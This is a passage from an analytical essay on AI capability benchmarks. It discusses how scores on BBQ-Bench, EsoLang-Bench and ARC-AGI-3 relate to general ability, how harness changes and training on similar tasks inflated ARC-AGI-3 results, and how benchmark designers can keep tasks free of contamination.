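Wu and colleagues compared models' BBQ-Bench scores with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They describe the relationship as strong but not perfect, and give no coefficient. Knowing chemistry doesn't help anyone find a rule about the letters in a string, so the link probably exists because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which makes their scores on different tests correlate.

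Epoch AI's Capabilities Index summarises this common factor by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. It can serve as a rough check on EsoLang-Bench, the test in obscure programming languages:

| Agent | Capabilities Index | SWE-bench Verified | EsoLang-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
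| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.3 | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 76.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 | 73.3% | 24.7% |

The index puts the agents in the same order as EsoLang-Bench, except that the last two swap places. Its correlation with EsoLang-Bench is 0.89, compared with 0.78 for SWE-bench Verified. The swap is weak evidence of a separate skill, because Haiku 4.5 beat Kimi K2.5 almost entirely on Whitespace, where it solved 65 problems to Kimi's 25. In the other three languages combined, Haiku solved 14 of 240 problems and Kimi solved 11.

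Sharma and colleagues emphasise how widely EsoLang-Bench separates these agents. The standard deviation of their scores is 36.0 points, compared with 2.9 on SWE-bench Verified. A wide spread makes it easier to tell two agents apart, but it doesn't show that the test measures anything new. In a simple model of exams, a solver with ability *C* gets an average score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

on a test with difficulty *D*, where *a* says how sharply the test separates people. Suppose three solvers have abilities of 145, 150 and 155, and *a* is 0.3. On a test with difficulty 150, they score 18%, 50% and 82%. On one with difficulty 135, they score 95%, 99% and 99.8%. The first spread is about 14 times as wide, although the same single ability determines both sets of scores.

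One unusual agent can also account for most of the spread in scores. On LiveCodeBench, another coding test in the comparison, Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2% while the other five agents scored between 81.5% and 84.7%, which gives a standard deviation of 17.2 points.

To show that a novel test is more valid, researchers need an outcome outside the test, such as how well each agent works with a company's private programming language. They also need to check whether the test improves on a prediction from general ability. If *x* is the novel-task score, *g* the general index and *y* the outcome, the correlation that remains between *x* and *y* after allowing for *g* is

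$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose the general index correlates at 0.9 with the outcome and at 0.89 with the novel test, as it does with EsoLang-Bench. If the novel test correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, that correlation falls to about zero after controlling for the general index. If it correlates at 0.9, the correlation falls only to about 0.5. Six agents are far too few to distinguish these cases.

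Some results don't fit the idea of a single ability, though. A model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from examples without being good at finding one by exploring. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 92.5% to 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, but loses by 7.8% to 72.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The table doesn't list the harness used for each score, and differences in harness probably explain some of the reversal. But even with OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, reached only 38.3% on the public games.

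### Do they predict research work?

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, is fairly sure that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond can answer similar questions. But good answers to exam questions don't guarantee good research, because a researcher also has to choose the question, design experiments and decide what the results mean.

The way a model approaches a task may be more informative than its score. Some models in BBQ-Bench settled on a false rule early, which would hurt research too. A score of 90% on easy functions might hide this habit, because the first guess is usually right. Designers could record how often a model drops a hypothesis after contrary evidence, then check whether that predicts the quality of its research.

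Wu and colleagues say the rapid rise in BBQ-Bench scores suggests that research skills overall are rising sharply. But that depends on the scores correlating strongly with research skills, which they doubt.

TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports a different case for the ARC tests from Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He argues that each version is beaten when an important new capability arrives. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years until reasoning models appeared, and models that could work as coding agents saturated ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. If he is right, the tests are more useful for detecting new capabilities than for predicting them.

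If a benchmark is meant to signal important advances, a low score should also mean that none has happened. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Anyone using the games to judge whether the model could do original mathematics would have been badly wrong.

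### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

The ARC Prize Foundation says the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 test exploration, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning. The games require only what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple counting, and people solved all of them without instructions.

People solved all of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. The Decoder reports that the scoring baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who takes 15 actions where that player took 10 earns (10/15)², or 44%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

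Faisal gives both scores for several of the models below, and the second score for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's table. That score must come from a non-standard harness, because the record with the standard harness was 81.2%.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3%, public games only |
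| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Writing in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July, Alberto extended the trend and guessed that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but they did so in about eight weeks.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, even if AI learned to finish the games. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize now thinks leading models show an almost binary pattern, floundering until they understand a game and then playing about as efficiently as people do.

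The model's notes support this reading. For each game, the model invented a compact shorthand, with instructions such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to track the objects and its plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then others for fighting guards and predicting their patrols. One program compared its predictions with what happened next, the check that GPT-4.1 failed to make on BBQ-Bench.

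ARC Prize calls the result a step change in frontier models' abilities and meaningful progress towards generalisation. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI [artificial general intelligence] yet".

The benchmark is still informative, because the standard harness separates the leading models by more than 30 points and weaker models score far below the maximum with any harness. Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are being compared. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 both score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 35.0% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6 scores 95.0% and 99.95%.

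### Why did the scores rise so fast?

A score can rise because the tasks leaked, developers trained on similar tasks, the harness improved, or the model generalises better. These causes can combine.

Leaked games could help a model that remembers their rules. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games. A leak would produce such a gap, but the public games may simply be easier. Leaks are unlikely to explain most of the later rise in scores. The winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 72.56%, and Faisal says all the winning systems can run offline. A system could therefore do well without the hidden games passing through an AI company's servers, though the entrants had built their systems for this kind of game.

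Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out, and small models show how much it can raise scores. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained from scratch only on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took about four hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2, though nobody would expect it to write an email or do research.

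Large models may also have trained on similar tasks. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) summarises a finding by ARC Prize that models used the correct colours for ARC puzzles without being told them. The puzzles can be written as grids of digits that each stand for a colour, and a solver new to the format couldn't know which digit stands for which colour. This shows familiarity with the format, but not that the models had seen the particular puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that its harness settings don't specifically target the benchmark, but this doesn't rule out similar games in the training data.

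The effect of the harness is clearer because researchers can change it while keeping the model the same. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

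With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the other. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably comes from better handling of the game's history.

Still, the harness explains only part of the rise. With the standard harness for both models, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 55 points. Changing GPT-6 Astra's harness added another 37. Headlines that compared 7.8% with 99.9% attributed both gains to the model.

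Whether a harness gain counts as the system's own ability depends on what the harness contains. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible because an agent doing real work would also remember what it had already worked out, while a strategy hand-written for one game may be worthless in the next.

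If models have become better at generalising, they should also improve on unrelated tests. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is mixed. According to OpenAI, it scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Next Web notes that the two models tie at 61 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that Astra did worse on some tests, including long-context reasoning.

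These experiments would help to separate the causes:

| Cause of a high score | New hidden games of the same kind | A new kind of task of similar difficulty | The old harness with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked games | Score falls | Score falls | Gain mostly remains |
| Training on similar games | Score holds | Score falls | Gain mostly remains |
| Better harness | Score holds | Score holds if the harness is general | Gain disappears |
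| Better generalisation | Score holds | Score holds | Gain mostly remains |

The middle column matters most, because only a new kind of task can show whether higher scores come from better generalisation or from practice on similar games. Designers would need to test people on both the old and new kinds of task to check that the new ones aren't just harder. They should also run older models on both. If an older model's score drops as much as the newest model's, extra difficulty is a likelier explanation than special training.

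ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, may not settle the question. Its tasks are meant to require new ideas. If today's best models fail, it could be because their earlier success depended on practice with the old games, or because inventing an idea is harder than finding a rule. A second set of exploration games with a very different format would be a cleaner test.

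### Keeping the tasks new

A private test set is the most obvious remedy for leaks. *ARC Prize 2025* distinguishes public, semi-private and fully private tasks. The distinction matters because testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so a task stays fully private only if the model can run offline.

Keeping tests private makes them harder for outsiders to check. If ProgramBench's tests had been secret, its critics might never have found the undocumented seqtk commands. ARC Prize has set up an independent academic panel to audit its testing, as part of a programme that also certifies scores on its hidden tasks. The panel is a reasonable substitute for publishing the tasks, especially because five AI companies sponsor ARC Prize, but readers still have to trust the panel.

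Testing can also be expensive. In March, TBPN Digest reported a limit of $10,000 per verification run, but ARC Prize's September runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. Repeating all twelve runs would cost a university group more than $300,000.

Generating new tasks replaces the old ones before developers can train on them. This takes little effort and protects against memorised answers, but a public generator also gives developers unlimited practice material. Wu and colleagues suggest adding harder functions or allowing fewer queries as models improve.

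OpenAI tried a version of this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It was concerned that models had seen the older flaws, so it built a new set from flaws dating from June to August 2026:

| Model | Original ExploitBench | New set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorized. Comparing the two models is more useful. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.3 times as high as its predecessor on the old set and about seven times as high on the new one. Both models looked very capable on the old set, which hid most of the difference between them.

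But The Next Web reports that OpenAI later changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the new set from 5.5% to 11.5%, using a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and then said it was looking into changing it back. With 11.5%, the ratio falls from seven to about three and a half. The set is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't run the test to see which figure is fairer.

A designer could make fresh tasks easier to check by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them before testing and the tasks themselves afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that the designer hadn't swapped the tasks, look for faulty ones and rerun the models. But each set works only once, and comparing results across years requires testing some older models again on every new set.

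New task families protect best against practice on a known format, but they need new ideas, new software and new human testing. Epoch AI's benchmark developers say costs rise as AI improves, because only longer and more impressive tasks remain difficult. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, says models had saturated many of its early tasks before its release. Burnham suggests publishing a few sample tasks early and moving on if models solve them. He also thinks a benchmark that is saturated on the day it appears can be valuable, because it shows what AI can already do.

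| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost to outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Memorised answers | Training on the same format; exposure during testing | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
| Fresh generation | Memorised answers | Training on the generator's other tasks | Small, if the designer publishes each set after use |
| New task families | Practice on a known format | Developers adapt once the format is public | People must judge each new design and repeat the human tests |

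Unsolved problems avoid some of these trade-offs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematical questions that nobody has answered, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. The designer can publish everything, because there is no answer to leak. But Burnham says the main bottleneck is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by computer. The set also shrinks whenever a model succeeds, and with so few problems, one lucky choice can make a model look much better than it is.
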